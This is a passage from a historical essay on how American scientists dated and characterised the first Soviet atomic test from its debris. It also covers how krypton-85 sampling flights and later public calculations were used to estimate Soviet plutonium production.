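and λ₁ − λ₂ is 0.0189 per day. Suppose a chemist measures a ratio of 10.2 on 8 September. Then t = ln(12.3 / 10.2) / 0.0189, which is 9.9 days, and the fissions took place on 29 August.

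Because both isotopes are cerium, any loss during the chemical separation leaves their ratio unchanged. The chemist can distinguish them with aluminium sheets, since cerium-144 decays into an isotope of praseodymium that emits electrons which penetrate much further than those from cerium-141. The pair stayed in use for a long time, and *Radiochemical Procedures for Selected Radionuclides in Environmental Samples* (Pecci, Drevinsky and colleagues, 1965), an Air Force laboratory manual, gives methods for both isotopes.

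The ratio of the cerium pair changes by less than two percent a day, so a small error in the ratio becomes a large error in the date. If the detector registers 10,000 decays of cerium-141 and, in the same time, about 1,000 of cerium-144, the random errors are 1 percent and 3.2 percent, which combine to about 3.3 percent in the ratio. Dividing by the daily change of 0.0189 gives an error of 1.8 days. Counting for longer reduces this error, but it does not correct mistakes in the fission yields. If the ratio of yields is 5 percent wrong, the date shifts by more than two and a half days.

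The yields also depend on the bomb's fuel. For uranium-235 they are 5.85 and 5.50 percent, which gives a starting ratio of only 9.3. A chemist who assumed a uranium bomb and measured a ratio of 10.2 would calculate an explosion date later than the measurement. The choice of fuel shifts the cerium date by about two weeks, so a laboratory using this pair had to know the fuel or confirm the date with other isotopes.

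Molybdenum-99, which Tracerlab found on 7 September, decays much faster, with a half-life of 66 hours. Its ratio to barium-140 halves every three and a half days, so a 1 percent error in the ratio shifts the estimated date by little more than an hour. But only a tenth of the molybdenum remained nine days after the explosion, and about one part in 400 by 22 September.

### The Navy's rainwater

The Naval Research Laboratory dated the explosion from radioactive dust in rainwater. Friedman and colleagues recall that the idea came from a gamma-ray detector on the laboratory's roof, which gave higher readings when it rained. When they set a shallow tray on top of the detector, the count of natural radioactivity rose as the tray filled. The dust was spread through a lot of water, so Friedman asked the laboratory's chemists how to concentrate it.

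They borrowed a method used to treat Washington's drinking water. The waterworks added a fifth of a gram of aluminium sulphate per gallon, which formed clumps that carried silt to the bottom of the reservoir. The chemist Peter King thought the same clumps would collect fission products and could concentrate them ten-million-fold. In June 1948 his colleague Luther Lockhart tried this in the Virgin Islands, where people stored rainwater in concrete cisterns. He treated 2,500 gallons of old rainwater and brought back five gallons of sludge. It contained yttrium-91, cerium-141 and cerium-144 in the proportions expected from the Sandstone tests. The Navy classified his report Top Secret, and for a time Lockhart and his co-author were not allowed to read it.

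Next the Navy looked for signs of a Soviet test that the United States had missed, if there had been one. In July a chemist, Jack Kane, sampled pond water on Shemya, at the end of the Aleutian chain, and then on Kodiak in Alaska. He found no fission products, and the Navy group concluded that the Soviets had not exploded a bomb in the air for several years. Two sites were probably too few to support that conclusion, since the cloud from a single test might have passed over them without rain. In Truk, where the group expected debris from American tests, the water in an abandoned Japanese swimming pool was radioactive, and the moss was even more so.

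The collecting surface had to be clean. Janitors scrubbed a roof at the laboratory, but the next rain still washed out fission products it had absorbed from earlier American tests. The Navy therefore bought corrugated aluminium roofs of a thousand square feet each and installed them in Washington and on Kodiak, with new gutters leading to a tank. They were ready in April 1949, and the Kodiak samples showed no fission products from then until the end of August.

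The Kodiak detector gave a strong signal when it rained between 6 and 12 September and again between 13 and 17 September. In Washington, the air monitor responded on 10 September, and the laboratory sampled the next rain on the 13th. The Kodiak samples gave tens of thousands of counts per minute from each of the main fission products. When the Air Force sent one of its B-29 filters for comparison, the filter gave only a few counts per minute, and the Navy chemists decided it was not worth their time.

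Rain can wash debris onto a roof from far more air than an aeroplane can filter. A B-29 passed about 30,000 cubic feet of air through its filter paper in an hour, or 90,000 in a three-hour exposure. Rain falling from 10,000 feet onto a thousand-square-foot roof passes through 10 million cubic feet. It does not remove all the debris from that air, but more air keeps blowing in while it rains. However, the laboratory had to wait for rain and could not choose which part of the debris cloud to sample.

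### Comparing the dates

Several groups dated the explosion. Burr gives most of their results in his summaries of the 1949 documents, and Invention & Technology adds Tracerlab's.

| Who | Evidence | Date of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Tracerlab | Filter papers | 29 August, 0000 GMT |
| AFOAT-1, 19 September | Results from Tracerlab and other laboratories | 27 to 30 August |
| Vandenberg, 22 September | AFOAT-1's findings and the Bush panel's review | 26 to 29 August |
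| Naval Research Laboratory, 22 September | Rainwater | Probably not before 24 August |
| Weather Bureau, 29 September | Winds traced backwards | 27 to 29 August |
| Los Alamos, 4 October | Filter sample sent by AFOAT-1 | Debris probably a month old or less |

The bomb exploded at 0100 GMT on 29 August, one hour after Tracerlab's estimate of 0000 GMT. The estimate was this close partly by luck. AFOAT-1 relied mainly on Tracerlab's work and still gave a range of four days, and "0000 GMT" may have meant only the start of that day. Tracerlab did have an advantage over the others, because it got fresh samples early, while the molybdenum was still measurable, and received many more as the special flights continued.

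AFOAT-1 sent Spence at Los Alamos a sample for a different purpose, so that a second laboratory could check whether the radioactivity really came from recent fission. An age of "one month or less" was enough for that. The Navy's limit of 24 August gave the earliest likely date but no latest one. Old debris may have been one reason for caution. The cerium-141 from the Sandstone tests had almost all decayed, so any cerium-144 left over from them would make a sample look older than it was.

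The British had debris from their own flights, and the Atomic Energy Commission issued an interim report on their work on 22 September. Vandenberg told the Secretary of Defense the same day that scientists from Britain, the Commission and the Office of Naval Research had confirmed the Air Force's conclusions. Not all of these confirmations were independent, since Spence had trained the laboratory whose work he was checking, and the British knew what result the Americans expected. But the Navy had collected its own samples by a different method, and a mistake in Tracerlab's handling of filter papers was very unlikely to explain the fission products in rainwater collected in Alaska.

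### Ruling out a reactor accident

If a single explosion made all the fission products, every pair of isotopes should give the same date. Invention & Technology calls these dates "radioactive birthdays". In reactor debris, different pairs give different dates. If a uranium reactor ran steadily for 200 days and then burst, its molybdenum-99 and barium-140 would have stopped accumulating long before the accident, because they were decaying as fast as the reactor made them. An analyst who measured them immediately and assumed they came from a bomb would calculate an age of about eight days. Cerium-144 would still have been accumulating when the reactor burst, and the cerium pair would give an age of about nine weeks.

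This test cannot exclude a new reactor that runs out of control the first time it starts, since its fission products would also have formed at the same time. But such a reactor would blow itself apart after splitting a minute amount of uranium, too little to account for the debris the Air Force was finding from Guam to the British Isles.

The agreement of the dates was also evidence against an American plant as the source of the radioactivity. So were the barium and cerium on the filters, which do not escape from a plant as gases. Hillenkoetter's note to Truman, the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), had suggested that low winds might first have carried gases from Hanford westward over the Pacific.

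The Bush panel considered several other explanations and found none of them technically likely. According to its findings, as reproduced by Northrup and Rock, even the unlikely explanations that fitted the chemistry would have required enough plutonium to make a bomb.

### The plutonium core and the uranium around it

The Bush panel concluded that the bomb's nuclear composition resembled that of the device tested at Alamogordo, New Mexico, in July 1945. That device had a plutonium core inside a tamper, a heavy shell of natural uranium that reflected neutrons back into the core and briefly held it together as it exploded.

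The best evidence for the tamper was neptunium-239, which forms when neutrons escaping from the core hit the tamper's uranium-238. Tracerlab could measure the neptunium's radioactivity, but it needed a reference sample to work out how much uranium had been exposed, and nobody had made one. Los Alamos irradiated the material over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on Monday. Neptunium-239 has a half-life of only 2.4 days, so by then less than two percent of the original amount remained in the debris. According to Northrup and Rock, AFOAT-1 could firmly conclude from the comparison that the Soviet bomb contained natural uranium. Reactors also produce large amounts of neptunium, so this evidence was useful only after the dates had pointed to a bomb.

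Invention & Technology says that Tracerlab inferred the design from finding both plutonium and uranium-238 in the debris. Neither is conclusive by itself. Uranium-238 occurs in ordinary soil, which a test near the ground throws into the air. Even a bomb with a uranium-235 core leaves some plutonium if it has a uranium tamper, because all the neptunium it produces turns into plutonium within a few weeks. Fission products can distinguish a plutonium core from a uranium-235 one, because plutonium produces more than ten times as much silver-111 and ruthenium-106. The panel's list of identified fission products included silver and ruthenium, which may be how AFOAT-1 could call the device a plutonium bomb on 19 September.

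Direct proof of plutonium came later, from the Kodiak rain. Richard Baus and Lockhart separated a sample that gave about ten counts per minute of alpha particles, which consist of two protons and two neutrons and are emitted by plutonium as it decays. That rate corresponds to about a tenth of a billionth of a gram of plutonium. Another Navy physicist, Maurice Shapiro, recorded the particles' tracks in thick photographic emulsion. The length of a track depends on the particle's energy, and these tracks were the right length for plutonium.

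The tracks could not show whether the plutonium had been through an explosion. Los Alamos purified the sample, and a chemist at the University of California measured its isotopes. The mixture indicated a bomb, not a reactor accident, probably because a bomb exposes its leftover plutonium to an intense burst of neutrons, which turns some of it into other isotopes. Northrup and Rock do not give the proportions.

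The government guarded the plutonium finding more closely than news of the test itself, keeping it Top Secret for more than twelve years. It nearly became public on 28 October, when Atomic Energy Commissioner Sumner Pike mentioned it casually in an after-dinner speech to a conference on Geiger counters. Reporters were present, but as Friedman and colleagues remember it, nobody outside the programme noticed.

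The Nagasaki bomb had the same combination of materials. The Soviets had obtained its design through spies, but the debris could not have proved this, because it revealed only the materials and not their dimensions or how the bomb compressed them. A competent team working alone might well have chosen natural uranium for the tamper. Invention & Technology nevertheless treats the resemblance as proof of massive espionage. Firmer evidence of spying came a few months later with the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow.

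### Finding the place, time and power

Meteorologists trace debris back to its source by starting from where and when an aircraft collected it. They use wind charts to work out where that air was several hours earlier, then repeat the calculation from there. Errors accumulate at each step, and winds at different heights blow in different directions. One sample gives only a path, and the source could lie anywhere along it. The laboratory's date for the debris shows how far back to follow the path, and paths from several samples may cross near the source.

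The Bush panel located the source only broadly, between the 35th and 170th meridians east. At the latitude of the actual test site, that range spans about 6,000 miles, from just west of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka, so it placed the explosion in or near the Soviet Union but no more precisely. The Weather Bureau's report of 29 September gave a narrow range of dates, but AFOAT-1 had already dated the explosion by then, and the report may have relied on that result.

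The weak acoustic signals that analysts later found at two stations were much more useful. According to Time's *Detecting the Tests*, an explosion in the lower atmosphere puts almost half its energy into shock waves. These fade into slow changes of air pressure that a microbarograph, a very sensitive recording barometer, can detect more than a thousand miles away. Arrival times at two stations are not enough to determine the explosion's latitude, longitude and time, so the analysts must also have used the direction of the waves or the evidence from the debris.

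Northrup and Rock report that the signals placed the test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, at 0100 GMT, with a yield of about 20 kilotons (equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT). Burr reports that the location was accurate to within 100 miles and the time to within 10 minutes. These margins are consistent, since sound travels roughly 110 miles in 10 minutes.

This result was slow to appear in other government papers. Sands, Norris and Cochran found in *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985* (1986) that until at least mid-1953 the Atomic Energy Commission thought the test took place on or about 27 August. Various papers put it near Semipalatinsk, near the Aral Sea, or around the north-eastern shore of the Caspian, more than a thousand miles from the true site. Either the analysts rechecked the acoustic records well after 1949, or AFOAT-1 did not share the result widely.

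The yield was easier to agree on. The amount of debris and the weather data had already suggested about 20 kilotons. According to Sands and colleagues, an intelligence committee used the same figure in December 1950 and widened it to 10 to 20 kilotons in January 1953, both times assuming the bomb contained six kilograms of plutonium. Chemists can find what fraction of the core split by comparing fission products with leftover plutonium, but they need to know or assume the core's mass to calculate the yield. Lobner, in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*, puts the actual yield at about 22 kilotons.

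### What the debris could not tell

None of these measurements showed how many more bombs the Soviet Union had. The debris would have been the same whether Soviet scientists had exploded their only bomb or the first of twenty. The debris showed that they had made at least one core's worth of plutonium, perhaps six kilograms, but not how long this had taken or how fast their reactors were making more.

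The Air Force soon had to estimate Soviet strength anyway, and on 6 October 1949 its intelligence staff reported to its planners that the Soviet Union could bomb the north-western United States and return, and could reach targets further east on one-way flights. Burr notes that this estimate had little to do with the real situation. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not begin making them in quantity until 1953.

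Analysts learned only a little more from later tests. According to American estimates, the third Soviet test, in October 1951, used a core of plutonium and uranium-235, which meant that Soviet enrichment plants had begun to produce bomb material. The debris did not show how much the plants were producing, because it came only from bombs that the Soviets exploded, while their reactors and reprocessing plants kept adding to the stockpile between tests.

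## Krypton-85 as a sign of plutonium production, and the flights that collected it

In March 1951, R. C. Maude and Doyle Northrup of AFOAT-1 proposed a way to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made without waiting for more bomb tests. *Atomic Spies in Southern Skies* (Dorling, 2016) quotes their memorandum. A reactor running on natural uranium makes krypton-85 in direct proportion to its plutonium, and the gas escapes when a plant dissolves the fuel. The krypton-85 in the world's air is therefore a measure of all the plutonium separated worldwide. American officials could calculate how much gas Hanford had released since 1945, and they had a fair idea of how much had come from Chalk River, the Canadian reactor site. As far as they knew, the British had released none but would be processing plutonium in quantity by the autumn. Subtracting these amounts from the total would leave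 the Soviet share.

Maude and Northrup hoped to measure the total to within about 5 percent in six to eight months, but the error in the Soviet share would have been larger. If Soviet plants had released a fifth of the world's krypton-85, a 5 percent error in the total would have meant a 25 percent error in the Soviet figure, even with exact figures for every other source.

### Why krypton-85

According to Schoeppner, early monitoring efforts looked for xenon-133, iodine-131 and krypton-85.

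Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so less than one part in 5,000 is left after a plant lets its fuel cool for 100 days. Filters can catch most of what remains, and rain washes out much of what escapes. Grazing animals concentrate iodine in their thyroid glands, where a laboratory may eventually detect it, but this is too slow and unreliable for monitoring a plant. Xenon-133, the gas that American aircraft had looked for over Germany, decays even faster and is gone by the time a plant normally opens the fuel.

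Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a slightly longer half-life than krypton-85. The table compares tritium, krypton-85 and iodine-129, a very long-lived form of iodine. Its figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency, as reproduced by Schoeppner, and are for fuel containing 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, the amount the agency considers enough for a first bomb. The fuel is natural uranium from a Magnox reactor, a British gas-cooled type, and has cooled for a year. A terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion becquerels.

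| Fission product | Half-life | Activity in the fuel | Share released to the air | Activity released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton-85 | 10.8 years | 110 TBq | 100% | 110 TBq |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 4.3 TBq | 30% | 1.3 TBq |
| Iodine-129 | 16 million years | 0.000013 TBq | 8% | 0.000001 TBq |

The plant releases about 85 times as much krypton-85 as tritium, measured by radioactivity. Most of the tritium leaves in liquid waste, usually as part of water molecules. Power reactors and plants that make tritium for hydrogen bombs also release it, so tritium in the air is weak evidence of plutonium production. Schoeppner estimates that tritium gas can be detected only within about 10 kilometres, even from a plant that separates 120 kilograms of plutonium a year. Less than a milligram of plutonium escapes out of 8 kilograms.

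Krypton-85 passes through ordinary filters, so trapping it takes special equipment, which AFOAT-1 thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to pay for. Plant managers also had no strong safety reason to trap it, because the body does not take up krypton as it does iodine.

The gas also lasts long enough to provide a record of past production. About two thirds of the krypton-85 released in 1945 was still in the air in 1951, so AFOAT-1 could begin measuring late and still account for earlier years. Maude and Northrup wrote that the atmosphere contained no krypton-85 before 1944, which was very nearly true. *Krypton-85 in the atmosphere* (Korsakov and Tertyshnik, 2013) cites a calculation that cosmic rays maintain about ten curies of it worldwide, or a fortieth of a gram.

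### How much gas comes with a kilogram of plutonium

The ratio of krypton-85 to plutonium depends on how much of each a reactor makes per unit of heat. Engineers measure this heat in megawatt-days, where one megawatt-day is the heat a one-megawatt reactor produces in a day. A million megawatt-days make a terawatt-day.

Splitting one gram of uranium-235 releases about 0.96 megawatt-days of heat, according to *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986). Producing a terawatt-day of heat therefore requires splitting a little over a tonne. A thousand fissions leave three atoms of krypton-85 on average, according to Korsakov and Tertyshnik, so a terawatt-day leaves about 1.1 kilograms of the gas, with an activity of 0.44 million curies.

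This is somewhat too high for a plutonium-producing reactor. Some of its heat comes from fission of the new plutonium, which yields less than half as much krypton-85 as uranium-235 does, and some of the gas decays before the fuel comes out. A figure of 0.373 million curies per terawatt-day, about a sixth lower, allows for both effects. With natural-uranium fuel and short irradiation, such a reactor makes about 0.86 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, or 0.86 tonnes per terawatt-day. The ratio is then

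0.373 million curies / 0.86 tonnes = 0.43 million curies per tonne of plutonium

which is about 16 terabecquerels, or 1.1 grams of krypton-85, per kilogram of plutonium. A reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat would make about 78 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous running, and dissolving its fuel would release about 34,000 curies of krypton-85.

Other calculations give slightly different ratios. Schoeppner uses 17 terabecquerels per kilogram for lightly irradiated fuel from a heavy-water reactor, while the Magnox figures in the table give just under 14. The year of cooling explains only part of the gap, since without it the Magnox figure would still be below 15. An analyst who divided the same quantity of Soviet krypton-85 by 14 instead of 17 would estimate that the Soviet Union had made about a fifth more plutonium.

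The ratio also rises with burnup, the heat produced by each kilogram of fuel. While the fuel is fresh, krypton and plutonium both build up in proportion to the heat. Later, more of the plutonium splits or turns into heavier isotopes, so it accumulates more slowly, while fission keeps adding krypton. The kind of fuel matters too. Most power reactors use enriched uranium, in which more of the neutrons split uranium-235 and fewer turn uranium-238 into plutonium. For fuel just removed from an ordinary power reactor, Schoeppner gives at least 32 terabecquerels of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, nearly twice his figure for the heavy-water reactor.

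Cooling lowers the ratio of krypton-85 to plutonium in spent fuel because the krypton decays while the plutonium hardly changes. A year's cooling removes 6 percent of the krypton, five years 28 percent, and ten years nearly half. Power-reactor fuel that has cooled for ten years therefore releases about as much krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium as fresh fuel from a weapons reactor, so analysts cannot tell from the ratio alone which kind of fuel a plant has dissolved. Undissolved fuel releases almost no krypton-85, so the method does not detect its plutonium.

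Some sources release krypton-85 without adding plutonium to any stockpile. American naval reactors burn highly enriched uranium, which contains very little uranium-238 and so makes hardly any plutonium. A plant in Idaho dissolved naval and research-reactor fuel to recover the unused uranium. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate from the plant's wastes that about ten tonnes of uranium-235 had fissioned in the fuel it processed by 1980. At 0.44 million curies per terawatt-day, those fissions made about 4 million curies of krypton-85, as much as results from producing nearly ten tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. An analyst therefore needed full records of what American plants had dissolved. Krypton from Soviet submarine fuel could likewise be mistaken for evidence of Soviet plutonium.

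Bomb tests also add krypton-85. Fission that releases as much energy as a million tons of TNT makes about 24,000 curies of it, as much as producing 55 kilograms of plutonium does. The early bombs added a negligible amount, but the large hydrogen bombs of the 1950s added more because they got much of their energy from fission. In the mid-1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager told its scientific advisers that the tests were adding so much of the gas that the Commission would soon have to decide whether the krypton programme was worth continuing.

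### Collecting and counting the krypton

The krypton-85 from producing a tonne of plutonium, spread evenly through the world's air, adds only about one decay every four minutes to each cubic metre. A cubic metre of air contains only 1.14 cubic centimetres of krypton, nearly all of it non-radioactive, so a laboratory has to process a lot of air and separate out the krypton to measure such a small change.

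On the British sampling flights, a compressor in the bomb bay, driven by air from the engines, forced outside air into pressure bottles. A laboratory then used low temperatures to separate the krypton. One method is to liquefy the air and warm it gradually. Nitrogen and oxygen boil at lower temperatures than krypton, so they boil off first and leave krypton and xenon concentrated in the remaining liquid. Another method passes the air over chilled charcoal, which holds krypton more firmly than it holds nitrogen or oxygen. In either case, gas chromatography finally separates the krypton from the xenon by sending the concentrated gas through a packed tube, where the two move at different speeds.

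The laboratory puts the purified krypton into a counter and detects the electrons from its decays. It could measure gamma rays instead, but fewer than one decay in 200 produces one. When Korsakov and Tertyshnik checked some of their samples by gamma rays, they needed 30 to 40 litres of krypton and up to six days of counting.

Losing some krypton does not distort the result. Air everywhere contains 1.14 cubic centimetres of krypton per cubic metre, so the laboratory can measure the activity of each cubic centimetre of krypton it recovers and multiply by 1.14 to get the activity of a cubic metre of air. The main danger is contamination, for example by radon, which tends to collect with the krypton. Korsakov and Tertyshnik stored their samples for a month to let the radon decay.

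Their measurements began in 1971 at the Soviet Institute of Experimental Meteorology and required no aircraft. Each month the scientists took a sample of bottled krypton from plants at Novomoskovsk, Cherepovets and Yerevan, which produced it as a by-product of making oxygen from liquid air. One bottle held krypton from a huge volume of air. Readings from the same plant were usually within 15 percent of the year's average. Readings from Yerevan, about 1,500 kilometres further south, were 8 percent lower than those from Novomoskovsk.

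Results from two West German cities were on average 15 percent higher than the Soviet ones. Korsakov and Tertyshnik suggest they may have been higher because the German cities were closer to western Europe's reprocessing plants, or because the two groups had calibrated their instruments differently. If calibration was responsible, experienced laboratories working openly in the 1970s or later still disagreed by three times the 5 percent that Maude and Northrup had hoped to reach by the end of 1951.

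### Green Run and Bluenose

In 1949 Hanford deliberately released large amounts of radioactive gas as a trial for the detection programme. Schoeppner describes two operations: Green Run, which released mainly iodine-131, and Bluenose, which released krypton-85. Teams who knew what the plant had released, and when, could find out how far away their instruments would detect it.

A trial with iodine-131 required "green" fuel, which has cooled only briefly, because little iodine would have been left to follow after normal cooling. Soviet managers in a hurry for their first plutonium might also have dissolved green fuel, so iodine was a reasonable signal to test in 1949. But iodine would have stopped working as a signal once they let the fuel cool longer or installed better filters.

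Dorling uses the name Green Run differently, as the first code name of the British-American krypton monitoring programme. Both he and Schoeppner rely on Michael Goodman's *Spying on the Nuclear Bear* (2007). The name fits the Hanford release much better, because the age of the fuel made no difference to someone sampling krypton thousands of miles away. Officials may still have used it for both.

### Nomination and Music

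The Americans needed Britain's help to find out how much krypton British plants released, so that they could subtract it from the total. British scientists also helped develop the measurements. In the early 1950s, American officials who wanted to share more atomic information with allies cited how British information had helped the krypton programme.

The two countries' sampling flights were called Nomination and later Music. Schoeppner describes them as part of a wider effort to measure Soviet plutonium production, which also included Dragon Return, interviews with German scientists who had come home from the Soviet Union. The aircraft were Canberra B6 jet bombers based in Australia, and their crews sent the filled bottles to Britain for analysis. The B6 entered service in 1954, so these flights took place in the middle and later 1950s.

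Schoeppner says the Canberras flew over the Soviet Union, which is very unlikely for aircraft based in Australia. He gives their range as about 5,800 kilometres, but even the northern tip of Australia is about 6,000 kilometres from the nearest Soviet territory, not counting the return flight. There was also little reason to go, because Maude and Northrup wanted to measure the total amount of krypton-85 in the atmosphere. Air far from any plant is better for that than air over Soviet plants, where fresh gas can raise the reading. The Southern Hemisphere was an obvious gap in the survey because few aircraft had taken samples there.

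The same reason would explain why the flights were usually above 6 kilometres. Gas from the ground takes about a week to rise that far and mixes with other air on the way, so a nearby plant affects the sample much less. Fighters and anti-aircraft guns could easily reach 6 kilometres, although Schoeppner also mentions that spy planes at high altitude could not be shot down.

*Spying on the Nuclear Bear* dates the end of Music to 1958, when London and Washington concluded that the Soviet Union had enough weapons for virtually any war plan. The measurements continued, and that year the Americans were extending their own flights into the Southern Hemisphere. The book's coverage also ends in 1958, which may partly explain the date.

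### The American flights

The American programme developed slowly. In July 1951 a Defense Department panel gave the krypton method high priority and hoped it could also help locate Soviet plants. But the panel was troubled by how little anyone knew about the spread of krypton-85 through the atmosphere, according to the summary of its report in Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*.

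The best route for estimating the total krypton-85 in the atmosphere was a straight line from north to south. Winds in the middle latitudes carry the gas around the world in a few weeks, so samples from the same latitude should be similar whichever continent they come from. The gas takes one or two months to spread from there to the tropics and about a year to cross into the other hemisphere. Nearly all reprocessing took place in the north, so the concentration fell toward the south, and an estimate based only on northern samples would have been too high.

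High-altitude krypton sampling began in 1957 and 1958 under cover of the High Altitude Sampling Program, a real, unclassified study of fallout from bomb tests. U-2 reconnaissance aircraft and American versions of the Canberra flew the missions. Dorling describes an air intake in the U-2's nose that led to a series of filters. These filters caught dust for the fallout study but could not have caught krypton, so the secret part of the programme must also have needed containers for whole air.

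The first flights left from Texas, Alaska, New Mexico and the Panama Canal Zone. An April 1958 agreement allowed the Air Force to fly from Argentina as well. The Argentine government knew that the aircraft were collecting fallout, but the State Department forbade telling it about the krypton.

In July 1960 the United States asked Australia for a base from which to sample the air between 40 and 45 degrees south. It gave the fallout study as the public reason and explained its other reasons in a secret memorandum. Prime Minister Robert Menzies agreed the next day. An Australian defence official doubted that scientists would believe the cover story, since the results hardly seemed to justify the cost. The programme was code-named Crowflight because the aircraft flew "as the crow flies" and came back the same way.

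The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 on 1 May 1960, two months before the request to Australia. In May 1961 about 500 people demonstrated outside the base at East Sale, in Victoria, calling the U-2s spy planes. The flights did have an intelligence purpose, but the aircraft were collecting air over the ocean south of Australia. Burr notes that Eisenhower suspended U-2 photographic flights over Soviet territory after the shootdown, while air-sampling flights elsewhere continued. The declassified files therefore do not fit Schoeppner's account, in which U-2s sampled air over the Soviet Union well into the 1960s. The routes that Dorling traces ran over the Pacific, the Americas and the Southern Ocean.

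By 1965 the flights formed a weekly survey. One of the pilots, Captain Lackey, told a Melbourne newspaper that aircraft from Alaska, New Mexico, Panama and East Sale covered 80 degrees north to 60 degrees south, each group flying to the point where the next began. He added that it would help if all the flights followed the same line of longitude, because no fallout could then cross it undetected. The Australian part cost about $2.4 million a year. Two aircraft crashed in September and October 1962, killing four men.

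The Air Force moved the southern flights back to Argentina early in 1966, partly because it also wanted to collect debris from upcoming French bomb tests in the Pacific. Washington again did not tell the Argentine government about the krypton.

The Americans also sampled air on the ground. In January 1962 the Air Force Technical Applications Center, formerly AFOAT-1, was planning to install more B/20-4 air samplers. Burr describes the B/20-4 as a "heat exchanger" the size of a refrigerator that could measure rare gases such as krypton-85. It was small enough to operate inside an embassy or consulate, with or without the host government's approval. Burr also connects it with the "ground filter units" that the Defense Department began putting in embassies in 1964 to catch particles from bomb tests. A heat exchanger could cool air to extract krypton, while a filter would catch particles, so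 the units may have contained both, or the name may have covered two machines.

Ground samplers could run continuously and cost far less than flights. Gas from a nearby plant could distort their measurements of the world total, but it also made them useful for detecting a plant upwind.

### What the measurements told Washington

Officials closely guarded the purpose of the flights because the Soviet Union might trap the gas if it found out. The historian Jeffrey Richelson, quoted by Dorling, calls the use of krypton-85 to estimate Soviet production "the deepest secret of AFOAT-1". The gas itself was not secret, since French researchers had noticed it in the air by 1954. A Soviet physicist who knew how reprocessing worked could have seen that it might reveal plutonium production.

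Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, lists plutonium and enriched uranium production among the main concerns of Western atomic intelligence. Krypton-85 could help only with plutonium, because an enrichment plant does not split atoms. Unlike bomb debris, it offered a running total of plutonium that included material still in storage or in unexploded weapons.

It is much harder to establish whether that total was accurate. Neither Burr nor Dorling reports any figure for Soviet plutonium that American analysts derived from krypton. In September 1965 the State Department told its embassy in Buenos Aires that the samples allowed "a reasonably accurate estimate" of Soviet production, but this explanation for diplomats included no number or margin of error. The government ran the flights from several countries for years, which suggests that it found the results useful,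 but it may have valued a rough figure because it had so few others.

The method was also becoming harder to apply, because Britain and France were by then producing plutonium and their krypton had to be subtracted from the world total too. Burr writes that the flights planned from Argentina in 1965 targeted plutonium production by the "Sino-Soviets". Analysts could not use a world total to separate Soviet krypton from any that China was releasing.

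The figures that would settle the question were still classified when Burr assembled his collection. The CIA was withholding its estimates of the Soviet atomic stockpile, and the Air Force had refused to release an official history of the detection system's first six years. Burr found little documentation of how the intelligence agencies used the system's data. Much of the American memorandum of July 1960 also remains secret in Australia. Australia's Department of Defence refused to release the full text in 2002, saying that this would reveal sensitive cooperation and break a confidence owed to the United States. The National Archives of Australia upheld the deletions in 2016.

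Once scientists had begun to publish measurements of krypton-85 and enough was known about American plutonium production, the calculation could be done from public information. Von Hippel and colleagues used such information in 1986 to estimate an upper limit for the Soviet plutonium stockpile.

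## Calculating the Soviet plutonium stockpile from the world's air

The calculation by von Hippel and two colleagues grew out of their study of whether each superpower could check that the other had stopped producing material for nuclear weapons. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had said in 1982 that ending this production could be an early step toward disarmament. The answer depended on how much material the two sides already had, since a hidden plant making a tonne of plutonium a year would matter far more to a country with ten tonnes than to one with a hundred. The United States had published enough about its reactors for outsiders to estimate its stockpile, but the Soviet Union had not.

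They described their method for general readers in Scientific American's *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985) and gave the full calculation in a Princeton University report of July 1986. Like AFOAT-1's plan of 1951, the method is a subtraction:

Soviet krypton-85 = krypton-85 now in the air + krypton-85 that has already decayed − krypton-85 from everyone else

### A world average from ship voyages

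Scientists had been publishing measurements of krypton-85 since 1954, but most of the accurate ones came from Europe, within a few hundred kilometres of the British and French reprocessing plants. A plume from one of those plants could more than double a reading. The stockpile estimate therefore relied mainly on samples collected on ships sailing north or south through the Atlantic. These included profiles from 1964 and the early 1970s, and six more from voyages between late 1980 and the autumn of 1983.

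The unit is the picocurie per cubic metre of air. A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, or one decay every 27 seconds.

A simple average of a ship's samples would give too much weight to high latitudes, because a band of latitude near the pole covers much less of the Earth than an equally wide one near the equator. The share of a hemisphere's area that lies between latitudes a and b is

sin b − sin a

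so the strip from the equator to 30 degrees makes up half the hemisphere, and everything beyond 60 degrees only 13 percent. With each sample weighted in this way, the northern average came to 9.2 picocuries per cubic metre in late 1964 and 14.0 in mid-1972. For the 1980s the authors fitted a straight line to the averages from the six voyages, which gave 18.5 at the start of 1981 and 20.1 at the start of 1984.

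Measurements on land did not agree well with the ship measurements or with one another. For late 1980 the line gives 18.4, while the background levels extracted from station records were 17.7 at Ghent in Belgium, 20.4 at Freiburg in West Germany and 22.2 in Nevada. A station in the middle latitudes should read somewhat above the hemisphere's average, because the plants release their gas there. But Ghent had the lowest figure, even though it is much closer to the European plants than Nevada is. Differences in calibration, or in how each group removed the plumes from its record, probably explain part of the spread.

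The calculation then had to allow for the stratosphere, which begins about 10 kilometres up at high latitudes and 16 kilometres up in the tropics and holds about 18 percent of the air. Gas from the ground reaches it slowly. The only stratospheric measurements published by then were from Telegadas and Ferber, who in 1973 found about 10 picocuries per cubic metre there and 13.8 in the northern air below. The calculation assumed the same ratio at every date.

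The krypton-85 concentration was also lower in the Southern Hemisphere, at between 82 and 88 percent of the northern level on the voyages of the 1980s. With both corrections, the average concentration for the whole atmosphere was about 89 percent of the northern sea-level figure, or 17.9 picocuries per cubic metre at the start of 1984.

### The two-box model

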